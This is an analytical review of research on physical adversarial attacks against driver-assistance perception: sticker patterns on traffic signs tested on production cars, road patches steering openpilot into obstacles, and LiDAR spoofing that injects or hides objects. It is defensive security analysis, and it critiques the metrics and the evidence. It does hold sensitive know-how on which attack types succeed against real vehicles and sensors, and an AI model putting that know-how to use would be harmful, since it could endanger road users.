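Traffic-sign recognition is a driver-assistance feature that finds road signs with a camera and shows them on the dashboard. Car makers do not publish the neural networks behind it, so outside researchers can only put up a sign, drive past it and watch the display. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four car models this way. Its team included most of the people behind the simulated stop-sign study. Earlier tests of this kind had each covered only one model, and in one case the model could not be identified.

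### Thirty combinations at 5 mph

The team borrowed or rented its cars. It tested four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. It listed the fifth as a decoy under an agreement with the manufacturers, and it refers to the tested cars only as C1 to C4 in the results. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

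The team tested RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks from the simulated study. It chose them because they were the only hiding attacks shown to transfer between models in the physical world. It designed each pattern against either YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN, public detectors used as surrogates for the cars' own. The original code was still not public, so the team rebuilt all three attacks with advice from their creators. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates. The rebuilt SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the original.

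Three attacks on two surrogates give six patterns for each type of sign. The team tried the stop-sign patterns on two cars and the 25 mph sign patterns on three, for 30 combinations in all. They drove on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, the maximum allowed there, and started each run beyond the distance at which the car could detect a clean sign, about 50 m. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the clean signs in all three runs. The table gives the number of successful attacks in three runs.

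| Attack and surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, 25 mph | C3, 25 mph | C4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, an overall success rate of 6.67%. In their original papers, the three attacks averaged 51.6% on models they were not designed for. The results on the four cars also didn't follow the published ranking. FTE had the highest published transfer rate (89.8%, including a success against a commercial vehicle) but failed on all four cars, while one version of RP2, which had the lowest rate (18.9%), worked on C2 every time.

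The drop from 51.6% to 6.67%, which the team describes as almost an order of magnitude, combines poor model transfer with a stricter definition of success. The published rates are generally the share of video frames in which a detector erred, while the new rate is the share of whole approaches after which the car had not shown the driver the sign.

Three runs per combination is more than in earlier car tests, but still very few. The paper says that statistical significance cannot be calculated for a single combination because all three runs had the same outcome. However, an exact binomial interval doesn't require variation between runs. The 95% interval is 0 to 70.8% for zero successes in three runs, and 29.2% to 100% for three successes. The pattern in any one combination with no successes could therefore still work on half of all approaches. It is much less likely that many of them do,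 because the 28 failing combinations had no successes in a total of 84 runs.

The team also estimates that its results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. It got this figure by dividing the total sales of all five candidate brands by 13.3 million, the largest number of cars that could have had the feature. "At least" is hard to justify, because the sales total includes a brand the team did not test and the estimate assumes that every model of a brand uses the same system.

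### Spatial memorization

While looking for the cause of so many failures, the team found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory far longer than a tracker would. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. A stored stop sign would stay on the display until the car reached that place. A stored speed limit would appear on the display there, because these cars show a new limit only when they are halfway past the sign.

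C1 failed this test in every trial, while C2, C3 and C4 always passed, even when the sign had been visible for one second and then hidden for 60. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* calls the behaviour of these three cars spatial memorization, in which the system stores a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, however long that takes. A tracker typically drops an object after three seconds at most, and the longest memory in the stop-sign simulations was two seconds. The team waited no longer than a minute, so the memory may still have a time limit.

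The design suits the signs because a stop sign applies until the car reaches it and a speed limit applies from the sign onwards. A car that forgot either one when a lorry briefly blocked the view would be less useful. Nothing suggests that manufacturers introduced the design as a defence against attacks. But because one second of detection anywhere on the approach is enough to store a sign, it makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier.

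### Hiding must work every time, appearing only once

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect and store a sign during its approach, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability *f*. A hiding attack has to succeed all ten times, which has probability *f*¹⁰, while an appearing attack has to succeed at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰.

| Success at each chance | Hiding a real sign | Making a false sign appear |
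|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 34.9% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90.4% | almost 100% |

An attack that fools the detector in half of the frames will therefore almost never hide a sign, but will almost always make a false one appear. The usual metric is the average success rate over frames, which is 50% in both cases.

The paper's two new metrics, SysHA for hiding and SysAA for appearing attacks, apply this reasoning to the measurements that researchers already make. Let *d* be the distance from which the detector can find a clean sign, *v* the car's speed and *t* the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The car covers *vt* metres in that time, so an approach contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) chances to store the sign. Researchers usually measure success over *n* equal stretches of road, with results *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. Each stretch contains *m*/*n* chances,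 which gives:

SysHA = *f*₁^(*m*/*n*) × *f*₂^(*m*/*n*) × … × *f*ₙ^(*m*/*n*)

SysAA = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)^(*m*/*n*) × (1 − *f*₂)^(*m*/*n*) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*)

The conference slides for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* illustrate the formulas with an attack that never works on the first stretch of road and always works on the second. The average success rate is 50%, but SysHA is 0% because the system stores the sign in the first stretch, and SysAA is 100% because it stores the false sign in the second.

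The team then rescored the published attacks. It printed stop-sign patterns, measured them outdoors over 30 m and averaged the new metrics over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second. The model-transfer rows are averages over six other detectors.

| Attack | Average over frames | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
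| FTE, hiding, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2, hiding, model transfer | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding, model transfer | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding, model transfer | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, appearing, white-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, appearing, model transfer | 31.7% | 64.2% |

SIB's hiding attack looks three times as effective as its appearing attack in the white-box setting when success is measured frame by frame, but the appearing attack scores higher on the new metrics. A technical improvement can also make little difference on the new metrics. A published refinement of RP2's appearing version raised the frame average from 67.6% to 82.8%, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

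SysHA also does not count an attack's success at distances where the detector misses a clean sign too. For RP2 on YOLO v2, excluding those distances, which are beyond 20 m, lowers the white-box frame average from 56.8% to 35.3%. Because SysHA is a product of success rates, a stretch with 100% success does not change the result. A clean sign would score zero, since the detector never missed it within 10 m.

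Like the stop-sign simulation, the formulas don't account for the tendency of misses to cluster. They also use the share of missed frames as the probability that the system fails to store the sign for a whole interval *t*. If the detector misses every other frame for a second, the system still gets about ten good frames, and nobody outside the manufacturer knows whether that is enough to store the sign.

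The score also depends heavily on *t*, and the parked-car experiment shows only that *t* is at most one second. At 30 mph, the formula gives RP2 a white-box score of 15% if *t* is one second and 2% if it is half a second. So the 6.6% in the table is an average over guesses about an unknown design.

Oddly, RP2 and FTE score higher in the table on detectors they were not designed for than on the ones they were. The score is a product, so one small factor lowers it sharply, and each white-box attack did poorly over one range of distances. RP2 hid the sign in only 10.0% of frames between 5 and 10 m, and FTE in 3.1% between 15 and 20 m. Averaging over six detectors smooths out such gaps.

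### Does memory explain the 28 failures?

The paper suggests that memorization "might be" a major factor in why the attacks failed, but its tables offer little support for this. C1, the one car without long-term memory of signs, resisted all six stop-sign attacks. C2, which stores stop signs, was the only car that any attack fooled. If memory were the main obstacle, one would expect C1 to be easier to fool than C2.

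Two successes are too few to show whether memory helps or hinders attackers. Four-fifths of the 30 combinations involved cars that memorize signs, so two successes placed at random would both land on such cars 63% of the time.

C1 may also have some memory. The shortest wait in the parked-car experiment was 20 seconds, so a car that keeps signs for ten seconds would have failed the test just like one that keeps them for half a second. Even a short memory could help C1 keep a sign on display through a few missed frames. But the attacks in the simulated study also had to overcome that kind of memory, so having it would not make C1 an example of the new effect.

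The second argument for memorization compares success rates. The average SysHA for model transfer is 12.6%, which the team considers similar to the pattern on the cars, where 6.67% of attacks worked. However, the 12.6% is for speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the cars were driven at 5 mph, which gives them several times as many chances to store a sign. The formula gives a success rate below one in 100,000 with the average transfer rates for any of the three attacks, a detection range of 30 m and *t* = 1 second. Two combinations nevertheless succeeded in all their runs.

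A more plausible reading is that success depends mainly on the particular detector. Most patterns probably never came close to fooling the networks in these cars, in which case memory made no difference. The two that worked on C2 must have kept its stop-sign detector from registering the sign for long enough on an approach that lasts more than 20 seconds at 5 mph. An average transfer rate of 40% could mean that a pattern fools every detector 40% of the time, or that it fools two detectors in five every time. The results on the cars look more like the second case.

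Even that leaves most of the pattern unexplained. On C2, RP2 worked when the team designed it against Faster R-CNN but failed when it used YOLO v5, while SIB worked only with YOLO v5. None of the six speed-limit patterns worked on C2. The team suggests that manufacturers may tune accuracy separately for different signs, which is possible, but the team could not check it.

The main comparison also uses only clean signs. A stop sign with meaningless stickers of the same size would have shown whether C2 failed because of the designed pattern or because part of the sign was covered. If covering part of the sign was enough, the failure would be a safety problem that dirt or graffiti could cause without an attacker.

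### What the display leaves out

In the component tests of the previous section, researchers knew for each frame whether the detector had found the sign. In a production car, they get one yes or no per run. If the display shows a speed limit as the car passes, the detector may have found the sign at 40 m or at 4 m. If it doesn't, the detector may have missed the sign, or a later filter may have rejected a correct detection. On a public road, the displayed sign could also come from stored map data, but that is unlikely in these tests because no map would list a temporary stop sign on a car park roof.

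The test speed probably favoured the cars, so a pattern that failed on the roof could work on a street. From 50 m away, a car takes 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph and 4.5 seconds at 25 mph. If storing a sign takes one second and an attack has a 90% chance of preventing it each time, the chance of hiding the sign all the way is 9% at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. These figures illustrate the formula but do not predict how C1 to C4 would behave, because motion blur and vibration also change with speed.

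The rule for judging success also favoured the cars, because an attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the display showed the sign at any point before the car passed it. A warning that appears 5 m before the line leaves enough room to stop at 5 mph, but from 30 mph even a hard stop takes 15 m. Spatial memory can preserve an early detection indefinitely, but it doesn't help if the car first detects the sign too late to stop.

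*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* also did not measure braking. The tests used complete physical cars on a physical surface, but a human drove and the team observed a symbol on a screen. The symbol is the output of a whole recognition system, not a system-level effect, and it does not show whether the car uses the signs it recognizes to set its speed. In a car that only informs its driver, a missing symbol matters if the driver also misses the sign, which the stickers do not hide from people. In a car that sets its own speed from the signs it recognizes, the same error could change how it drives.

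The decoy makes it difficult for outsiders to repeat the tests on the same cars. They would have to try all five candidates, and a manufacturer may have changed its software since the tests. The team reported the two working attacks to the maker of C2.

### False signs on two more production cars

Much of the later research on signs still tests components rather than whole vehicles. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) put RP2 patches on a real 35 mph sign, photographed it from 0.76 to 4.58 m away and tested four image classifiers on the photographs. The unprotected classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. A car travelling at 25 mph covers the last 4.58 m in 0.4 seconds, and it could have stored the sign during the several seconds before that. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tests an attack with an infrared display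 at more realistic distances of 5 to 20 m, but it also measures only how classifiers perform.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which Chen Ma and colleagues published in November 2025, includes tests on production cars. Two of the researchers had also worked on the earlier commercial-car study. Their attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector mistakes for a particular sign but most people do not. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

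The team drove two cars from leading brands past printed pictures on a sunny afternoon. It tested a false 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a false "children crossing" sign, with the picture either ahead of the car or off to the side. Each car made ten passes per scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the dashboard and the central display. Between passes, the team moved the car away and made sure it had cleared its memory, so that a false sign left over from one pass would not count as a success in the next. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of passes.

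This result is higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks, probably in part because appearing attacks are easier, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to measure that effect. They used different signs and methods of making the pattern, and neither tried both kinds of attack on the same car. DiffSign also transfers unusually well at the component level. Its false stop sign fooled six detectors it was not designed for in 64% to 100% of frames, so it might depend little on memory.

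Spatial memorization matters more to the claim about night-time use. In the dark, the false stop sign fooled the detector in only 47.8% of frames. The paper argues that, with spatial memorization, the attack would succeed 100% of the time against the complete recognition system. The formula gives 99.8% for ten independent chances, but this is still a calculation, because the car tests took place in daylight and with other signs.

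The researchers again judged success by the display, so they used the CARLA simulator to test whether a false stop sign would make a car stop. DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while SIB's false sign caused none. In the earlier rescoring, SIB's appearing attack had reached a SysAA of 87.6%, although the set-up may have differed from the simulated one. Detection distance may explain why a high SysAA need not lead to a stop. In Ma and colleagues' outdoor films, YOLO v3 detected SIB's false sign only within about 15 m, but SysAA gives a detection at 5 m the same weight as one at 30 m. Equal weighting is reasonable for predicting whether a symbol will appear on the dashboard, but a planner has to receive the false sign while there is still room to brake.

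## Road-surface patches and automated lane-centring

Automated lane-centring is a level 2 driver-assistance feature that steers the car along the middle of its lane. It adjusts the steering many times a second, and each adjustment changes what the camera records next, whereas a car brakes for a stop sign once and its tracker can bridge a few missed detections on the way. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested lane-centring in openpilot, open-source software that owners can add to more than 80 car models by mounting a dashcam. As adversarial inputs, they used grey patches that looked like dirty road repairs. The patches left the painted lane lines intact but made the software detect bent ones.

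The paper reports a 100% collision rate in simulation and in a real car, but no real car drove towards a real patch in any of the tests. The software dates from 2019, so the results are for an old system.

### From lane lines to the steering wheel

Openpilot's lane-centring starts with a neural network that receives a camera image 20 times a second, together with a summary of what it computed from the previous image. The network outputs the left lane line, the right lane line and a suggested driving path, each as 192 points spaced 1 m apart. The software fits a smooth curve to each and combines them into one desired path. A controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow this path. The software then turns the steering wheel towards that angle 100 times a second, by at most 0.25° each time.

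Because of that limit, one bad image has almost no effect on the car's path. Even if the controller commands 90°, the wheel can turn only 1.25° before the next image arrives. Sato and colleagues calculate that this moves a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 mm. Simply adding together the twenty such movements in a second would give 6 mm.

They do not simply add, because each turn of the wheel starts from the angle the last one left. The angle changes the car's heading, and the heading changes its position. Suppose the front wheels turn at a constant rate *k*. For a car with speed *v* and wheelbase *L*, and for small angles, after *t* seconds:

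wheel angle = *kt*

heading = *vkt*²/(2*L*)

sideways movement = *v*²*kt*³/(6*L*)

Openpilot limits steering-wheel rotation to 25° a second. At that rate, a car travelling at 45 mph would move sideways 1 cm in the first quarter of a second, 9 cm in half a second and 69 cm in a full second. This assumes a wheelbase of 2.65 m and front wheels that turn 1° for every 16° at the steering wheel, which is a typical ratio.

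If a car drifts left in normal driving, the lane appears further to the right in the next camera image, and the controller steers back. A patch that covers many metres of road can bend the detected lane lines in that image too, so the controller keeps steering the wrong way. To do this, the patch has to work from positions that the car reaches only because of the attack.

### Recorded drives

The first test used recordings of human drivers in a Toyota RAV4 in California. The team chose 40 ten-second clips with no traffic close ahead, half from highways and half from local roads. They tried to push the car off course twice in each clip, once to the left and once to the right, giving 80 scenarios. A recording normally allows only an open-loop test, but the team approximately closed the loop by using a simple motion model to calculate where the steering would have taken the car, then shifting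 and rotating the recorded images to match.

An attack succeeded if the car moved 0.735 m sideways from its clean path on a highway, or 0.285 m on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. A RAV4 is 2.13 m wide with its mirrors, so these are the distances at which a centred car touches the line of a 3.6 m or 2.7 m lane. The success rate was 97.5% for the faintest patches and 100% for two versions that were more visible. The average time to success was about 0.9 seconds. By the formula above, a car steering at the maximum rate at 65 mph would take 0.8 seconds to move 0.735 m, so the patches must have kept the wheel turning near its limit for most of that time.

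The team also tried patches designed for a single image, with random shifts in viewpoint. With a patch area 36 m long, these succeeded in 50% of scenarios, against 100% for patches designed for the whole sequence. At 12 m, the rates were 0% and 66%. This is good evidence that the changing view matters, because both kinds of patch had the same area and the same aim of bending the detected lane.

The test conditions help explain the success rates near 100%. The team designed a separate patch for each scenario, with full knowledge of the network, and scored it on the same clip and with the same motion model used to design it. When the team added errors that put the car an average of 1 m from the path it had planned for, success fell only to 95%. Starting the car near the edge of its lane reduced success to 88% in the worst case. Changing the network had a larger effect. Patches made for one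 of three openpilot versions worked on the other two 63% of the time on average, although new patches designed for each version succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios.

### Printed paper and a simulated barrier

The recorded drives used digital patches. To check whether openpilot's own camera would capture a printed patch in the same way, Sato and colleagues built a paper road at 1:12 scale and mounted the dashcam over it on a tripod. The software's steering command was 0.9° to the right without the patch and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the 23.4° predicted from the digital design. With the patch, the commands stayed between 20° and 26° to the left under 12 light levels and from 45 camera positions.

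This was a physical test of the camera, the lane network and the controller, but it was open-loop. The camera stood still, so the test could not measure the time to lane departure. It used only one patch, representing a road area 12 m long. A third of the recorded-drive attacks failed at that length. The brightest setting, 1,210 lux, corresponds to an overcast midday. Shade under a clear sky is about 20,000 lux and bright sunlight is more than 100,000, so the test did not cover ordinary sunny weather.

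The team then connected openpilot to the LGSVL simulator, where the car approached a patch 70 m long from 50 or 100 m away. The simulator calculated tyre forces and redrew the scene as the car moved. The car crashed in every run, hitting a concrete barrier on the highway after 0.97 seconds on average and an oncoming truck on the local road after 1.36 seconds. These times must start when the patch takes effect, since a car at 65 mph needs 1.7 seconds to cover 50 m.

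| Test | Scenarios or runs | What counted as success | Result | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 80 scenarios | Sideways movement of 0.735 m (highway) or 0.285 m (local) within 2.5 s | 97.5–100% | 0.89–0.90 s to the required movement |
| Printed road, 1:12 | One patch, 12 light levels, 45 positions | Steering command close to the designed angle | 20–26° left throughout | None, as the camera stood still |
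| Simulator, highway, 65 mph | 18 starting positions | Car hits barrier | 100% | 0.97 s to impact |
| Simulator, local road, 45 mph | 18 starting positions | Car hits truck | 100% | 1.36 s to impact |
| Toyota Camry, 28 mph | 10 runs with false lane data, 10 without | Car hits cardboard boxes | 10 of 10 with, 0 of 10 without | Not reported |

The paper is inconsistent about the number of simulator runs. Ten repeats from each of 18 positions would make 180 runs per scenario, but the results list 100 out of 100. Either number is enough to show that the patch worked in these two scenes. Without the patch, the car strayed by less than 2 cm on average.

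The collision rates depend on where the obstacles were placed, though. The car had moved only 0.76 m sideways when it hit the barrier, so the barrier must have stood almost on the lane line. On a highway with a paved shoulder, the same steering error would still take the car out of its lane, but it would not necessarily cause a crash.

### What was physical in the Camry

For the vehicle test, the team installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it on a dead-end road at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which the system would engage. The car, its steering and brakes, Toyota's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, the road surface and the cardboard boxes beside the lane were all real. In place of a physical patch, the team modified openpilot to replace its lane network's output with a stored sequence of false lane lines from the simulator.

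With the false lane lines, the car hit the boxes in all ten runs, five times with its front and five times with its side. In the ten runs without the false lines, it never touched a box. The paper does not report how long the car took to leave its lane. At this speed, the steering limit alone implies that moving 0.285 m sideways takes about one second.

Replaying a stored sequence also removed the feedback from the camera. The false lines depended on the car's position in the simulator, but in the Camry they came in the same order wherever the car went, so what the camera saw could neither correct the steering nor make the error worse. The runs therefore show that a production car will carry out a damaging series of steering commands. The claim that a printed patch on that road would have produced those commands is an inference from the paper model and the simulator. Sato and colleagues acknowledge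 that they did not run an end-to-end test, which they attribute to the system's minimum speed and their lack of a private test track. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* lists the study under digital attacks, which seems fair.

The test is more informative about the safety features. Openpilot's lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lines as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the emergency brakes never engaged. The team suggests that Toyota sets its emergency braking to act only when a collision is almost certain. The brakes may also have failed to engage because cardboard reflects radar weakly. If so, a truck or a concrete barrier might have triggered them, but a test with cardboard boxes cannot show whether it would.

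### How much time a driver has

At level 2, the driver is supposed to correct any steering error, and the 2.5-second limit in the success criterion represents the driver's reaction time. The limit comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to begin acting. Other guidelines the team consulted use 3 seconds.

These figures are for braking, but Sato and colleagues apply them to steering because a driver whose car steers itself is as passive at the wheel as an ordinary driver is at the brake pedal. That is reasonable for someone whose hands are off the wheel, but a driver who is holding it may feel it turn and resist sooner. However, the car moves only about a centimetre sideways in the first quarter of a second, so the driver can see little at first.

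For the recorded drives, the exact limit hardly matters, because a driver who responded in half the assumed time would still, on average, be too late to keep the car off the lane line. At the simulated highway's figures, the car would be drifting sideways at 1.5 to 2.3 m/s when it reached the line, depending on how the steering built up. Even if it drifted no faster after that, it would move another 2.3 to 3.5 m, most of a lane, before a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time acted. The claim that an attentive driver would correct the deviation is therefore hard to defend if it means preventing the lane departure. It may still hold for preventing a crash, if the next lane is empty or the driver is quick.

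Drivers could also take over before the patch has any effect. In an online survey, the team showed 100 people still pictures of the approach and asked whether they would take the wheel. At 2.5 seconds before the lane departure, fewer than 15% said they would for the two fainter patches, about the same as for a plain road repair. Even for the most visible patch, the share who would take over stayed below 25% until the attack took effect. The survey excluded anyone who would take over on the same road with no patch, and respondents were not driving. The results support the claim that the patches did not look alarming, but neither the survey nor the Camry runs measured how quickly people recover control.

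Inattentive drivers would do worse. The team cites a driving-simulator study in which drivers had 6.2 seconds to prevent a crash after the assistance system stopped working, and 40% failed.

### Pixels and metres

A lane-detection network can score well on images but steer badly, or score poorly but steer well. The standard accuracy score, from a 2017 competition run by the company TuSimple, is the share of points sampled along each lane line that fall within 20 pixels of their true position. A second score, F1, counts a line as found if at least 85% of its points are within that distance, and balances missed lines against false ones.

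Neither score accounts for how a car uses the lines. If both detected lines run parallel to the real ones but 25 pixels to the side, every point fails, although the car may still follow the lane. A bend in the near part of a detected line makes only a few points fail, but the controller depends on those points. Both scores also give a line two lanes away the same weight as the line beside the car.

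In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen (2022) therefore scored networks by end-to-end lateral deviation, the car's largest distance from the lane centre during one second of closed-loop driving. They took 100 one-second clips, labelled the lane lines in all 2,000 images by hand, and reused the motion model and image-shifting method from the patch study. Each of four public networks steered the car through the clips with openpilot's controller, first on the clean road and then with a patch. In the table, lower deviation is better.

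| Network | Accuracy, clean | Deviation, clean | Accuracy, patch | F1, patch | Deviation, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.93 | 0.21 m | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 0.92 | 0.18 m | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.78 | 0.20 m | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 0.89 | 0.21 m | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 m |

On the clean road, PolyLaneNet was 15 points less accurate than SCNN but kept the car just as close to the centre. With a patch, it had the worst F1 score but the smallest deviation. PolyLaneNet describes each lane line with a single smooth curve, which reduces its accuracy somewhat on images but makes it harder for a patch to put a sharp bend in the line. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported that the most robust network by the standard scores was the least robust at driving.

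Sato and Chen's main statistical argument, that progress on the standard scores may have made driving worse, is weaker. It rests on negative correlations with deviation across the clean clips, which within each network were between −0.57 and −0.65 for accuracy and between −0.55 and −0.60 for F1. But deviation is an error in metres, so a negative correlation means that the car strayed less in clips where the network was more accurate, as one would want from a score. Their own alternative measures support this reading, because the average distance in metres between detected and true lines correlates positively with deviation.

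Under attack, the standard scores were poor predictors of how far the car drifted sideways. The correlations for accuracy, which measures how many points a network got right, ranged from −0.27 to 0.08, and only two of the four were statistically significant. Accuracy does not distinguish errors in one direction, which accumulate in closed-loop driving, from errors that alternate between left and right, which largely cancel. A patch produces the first kind because it pushes the lines the same way in image after image.

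Sato and Chen also propose a substitute that is easier to compute. It runs part of the driving software on the detections, as later planner-based scores for object detection do. The car acts on one real image, then follows the true lane centre for the next few steps. The substitute's average correlation with deviation was 0.95 under attack and 0.59 on the clean road, where plain accuracy did as well, with an absolute correlation of 0.60. The 0.95 probably overstates how well the substitute works, because the patched images came from the closed-loop run itself, after the car had begun to move off centre.

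The ranking changed when the researchers gave all four networks some extra training on similar roads. SCNN then had the smallest deviation under attack (0.52 m) and PolyLaneNet the second smallest (0.54 m), the same order as their accuracy. The paper's text still describes PolyLaneNet as the most robust. A standard score can therefore rank lane networks wrongly, but four networks on 100 clips are too few to establish how often this happens.

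### Openpilot and small cars in 2025 and 2026

The 2021 tests had no other vehicle nearby except the truck. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) put openpilot in simulated traffic, with a car ahead that could brake or cut in, and tested lane-centring together with adaptive cruise control, which sets the speed. Every simulation with an attack and no added protection ended in an accident. Attacks on the cruise control caused 17.5% of the accidents in which the car left its lane, because the car took bends too fast or swerved to avoid a collision. A test of steering alone would miss these accidents.

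Even without an attack, Openpilot hit the car ahead in a scenario with sudden braking on a curve, and in fast bends it came as close as 7 cm to a lane line. In the 2021 simulator, it had strayed by less than 2 cm. An accident rate of 100% under attack is harder to interpret when the car already runs so close to the line without an attack, because a slight disturbance may be enough to cause an accident.

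*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) examines a safety counterpart to the patch attacks, in which misleading patterns occur in the road scene without an attacker. It tests openpilot and LMDrive, a driving model that also processes language, again in simulation, using closed-loop runs in CARLA. It measures their final driving decisions as well as lane accuracy.

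*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports the recent test closest to the missing physical experiment, though with much smaller vehicles. A projector cast false lane lines onto a track while research cars followed it using a camera and a neural network. The projection, camera and cars were all physical, and the loop was closed. The projection caused large steering deviations without slowing the car's computer, so a monitor that tracked only processing time would not have detected the attack. The cars travelled at 1 to 2 m/s, about a tenth of the speed in the simulated local-road test. Because sideways movement grows with the square of speed and shrinks with a longer wheelbase, the size of those deviations does not carry over to a full-size car.

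## LiDAR spoofing from the laboratory to a moving vehicle

In LiDAR spoofing, the attacker sends false light to the sensor, so the point cloud is already wrong when it reaches the perception software. A patch on a sign or a road, by contrast, is a real object that the camera records correctly. Researchers can simulate spoofing by adding points to a recorded scan or deleting them, but it is much harder to know which points a real attacker could add or delete on a particular sensor. Hardware tests between 2019 and 2026 changed the answer several times, making some earlier simulated results more credible and others less so.

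### How false light becomes a false point

A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing its own light. If a laser pulse returns after Δ*t* seconds, the distance to the object is

*d* = *c*Δ*t*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two is needed because the pulse travels out and back. A reflection from a car 20 m away arrives after 133 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. Many sensors stack their lasers in 16, 32 or 128 layers, sweep them around the vehicle and complete 10 to 20 scans a second.

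A simple LiDAR receiver cannot distinguish its own returning pulse from one sent by another source. In an appearing attack, which the LiDAR literature calls an injection attack, false pulses make the sensor record reflections that never happened, and enough of these points can look like a wall or a car. In a hiding attack, or removal attack, false light makes the sensor place an object's points at another distance or record scattered noise instead, leaving too few correct points for the detector to recognize the object.

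### An attacker with 200 points

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested a sensor on the bench, modelled point clouds and simulated Baidu's Apollo, but did not drive a vehicle towards a false obstacle. Adding false points alone did not reliably fool Apollo's neural network, so the team searched for arrangements of points that would. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), the method produced a false obstacle 2 to 8 m in front of Apollo. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives the claimed success rate as 75%.

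The result of a simulated spoofing attack depends on the attacker-capability model, a description of what the attacker can do to the sensor's output. Let *A* be the set of changes that an attacker can make to a real sensor's scans, and *M* the set that the simulation allows. A simulated attack succeeds if some change in *M* causes a failure, but it carries over to the real sensor only if that change is also in *A*. If *M* includes changes outside *A*, the simulation can produce attacks that nobody can carry out, and if it omits changes in *A*, a system can survive every simulated attack and still fail against a real one.

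*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explicitly stated its *M* as at most 200 false points on a VLP-16, a 16-layer sensor. Within that limit, it presented a black-box attack that made a false car appear close ahead. A real car at that distance returns many more points, but detectors have to accept sparse clusters because a car that is far away or mostly hidden behind another returns few. The proposed defence, CARLO, checks whether a detected car blocks the laser as a solid object would. Both the attack and the defence were designed around an attacker with few points.

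### Nine sensors and three assumptions

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (NDSS 2024) measured nine LiDAR models from older and newer generations, whereas most earlier work had used only the VLP-16. It found that three common assumptions did not hold.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker could add only a few hundred points. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, summarize the improved capability as control over 99% of the points in an 83° sector, or about 7,000 points. That is 35 times the 200-point limit used in 2020, so detectors and defences that withstood 200 points need to be tested again.

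The 2019 attack also assumed that the attacker can choose where the false points go, which requires predicting where the sensor will measure next. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, and *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that this undermines attacks that inject a chosen shape. The 2019 attack is now more credible against older sensors than it was at the time, but it does not carry over to newer ones with random timing.

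The 2024 study found that hiding an object does not require the same foreknowledge, although researchers had assumed it did. A flood of false pulses, even randomly timed, can replace nearly all points in an 80°-wide sector with noise. The attack hid five parked cars in physical tests and appeared effective in a driving simulation. It worked much less well on sensors with pulse fingerprinting, which send pulses in pairs and accept a reflection only if its two pulses return with the same interval between them.

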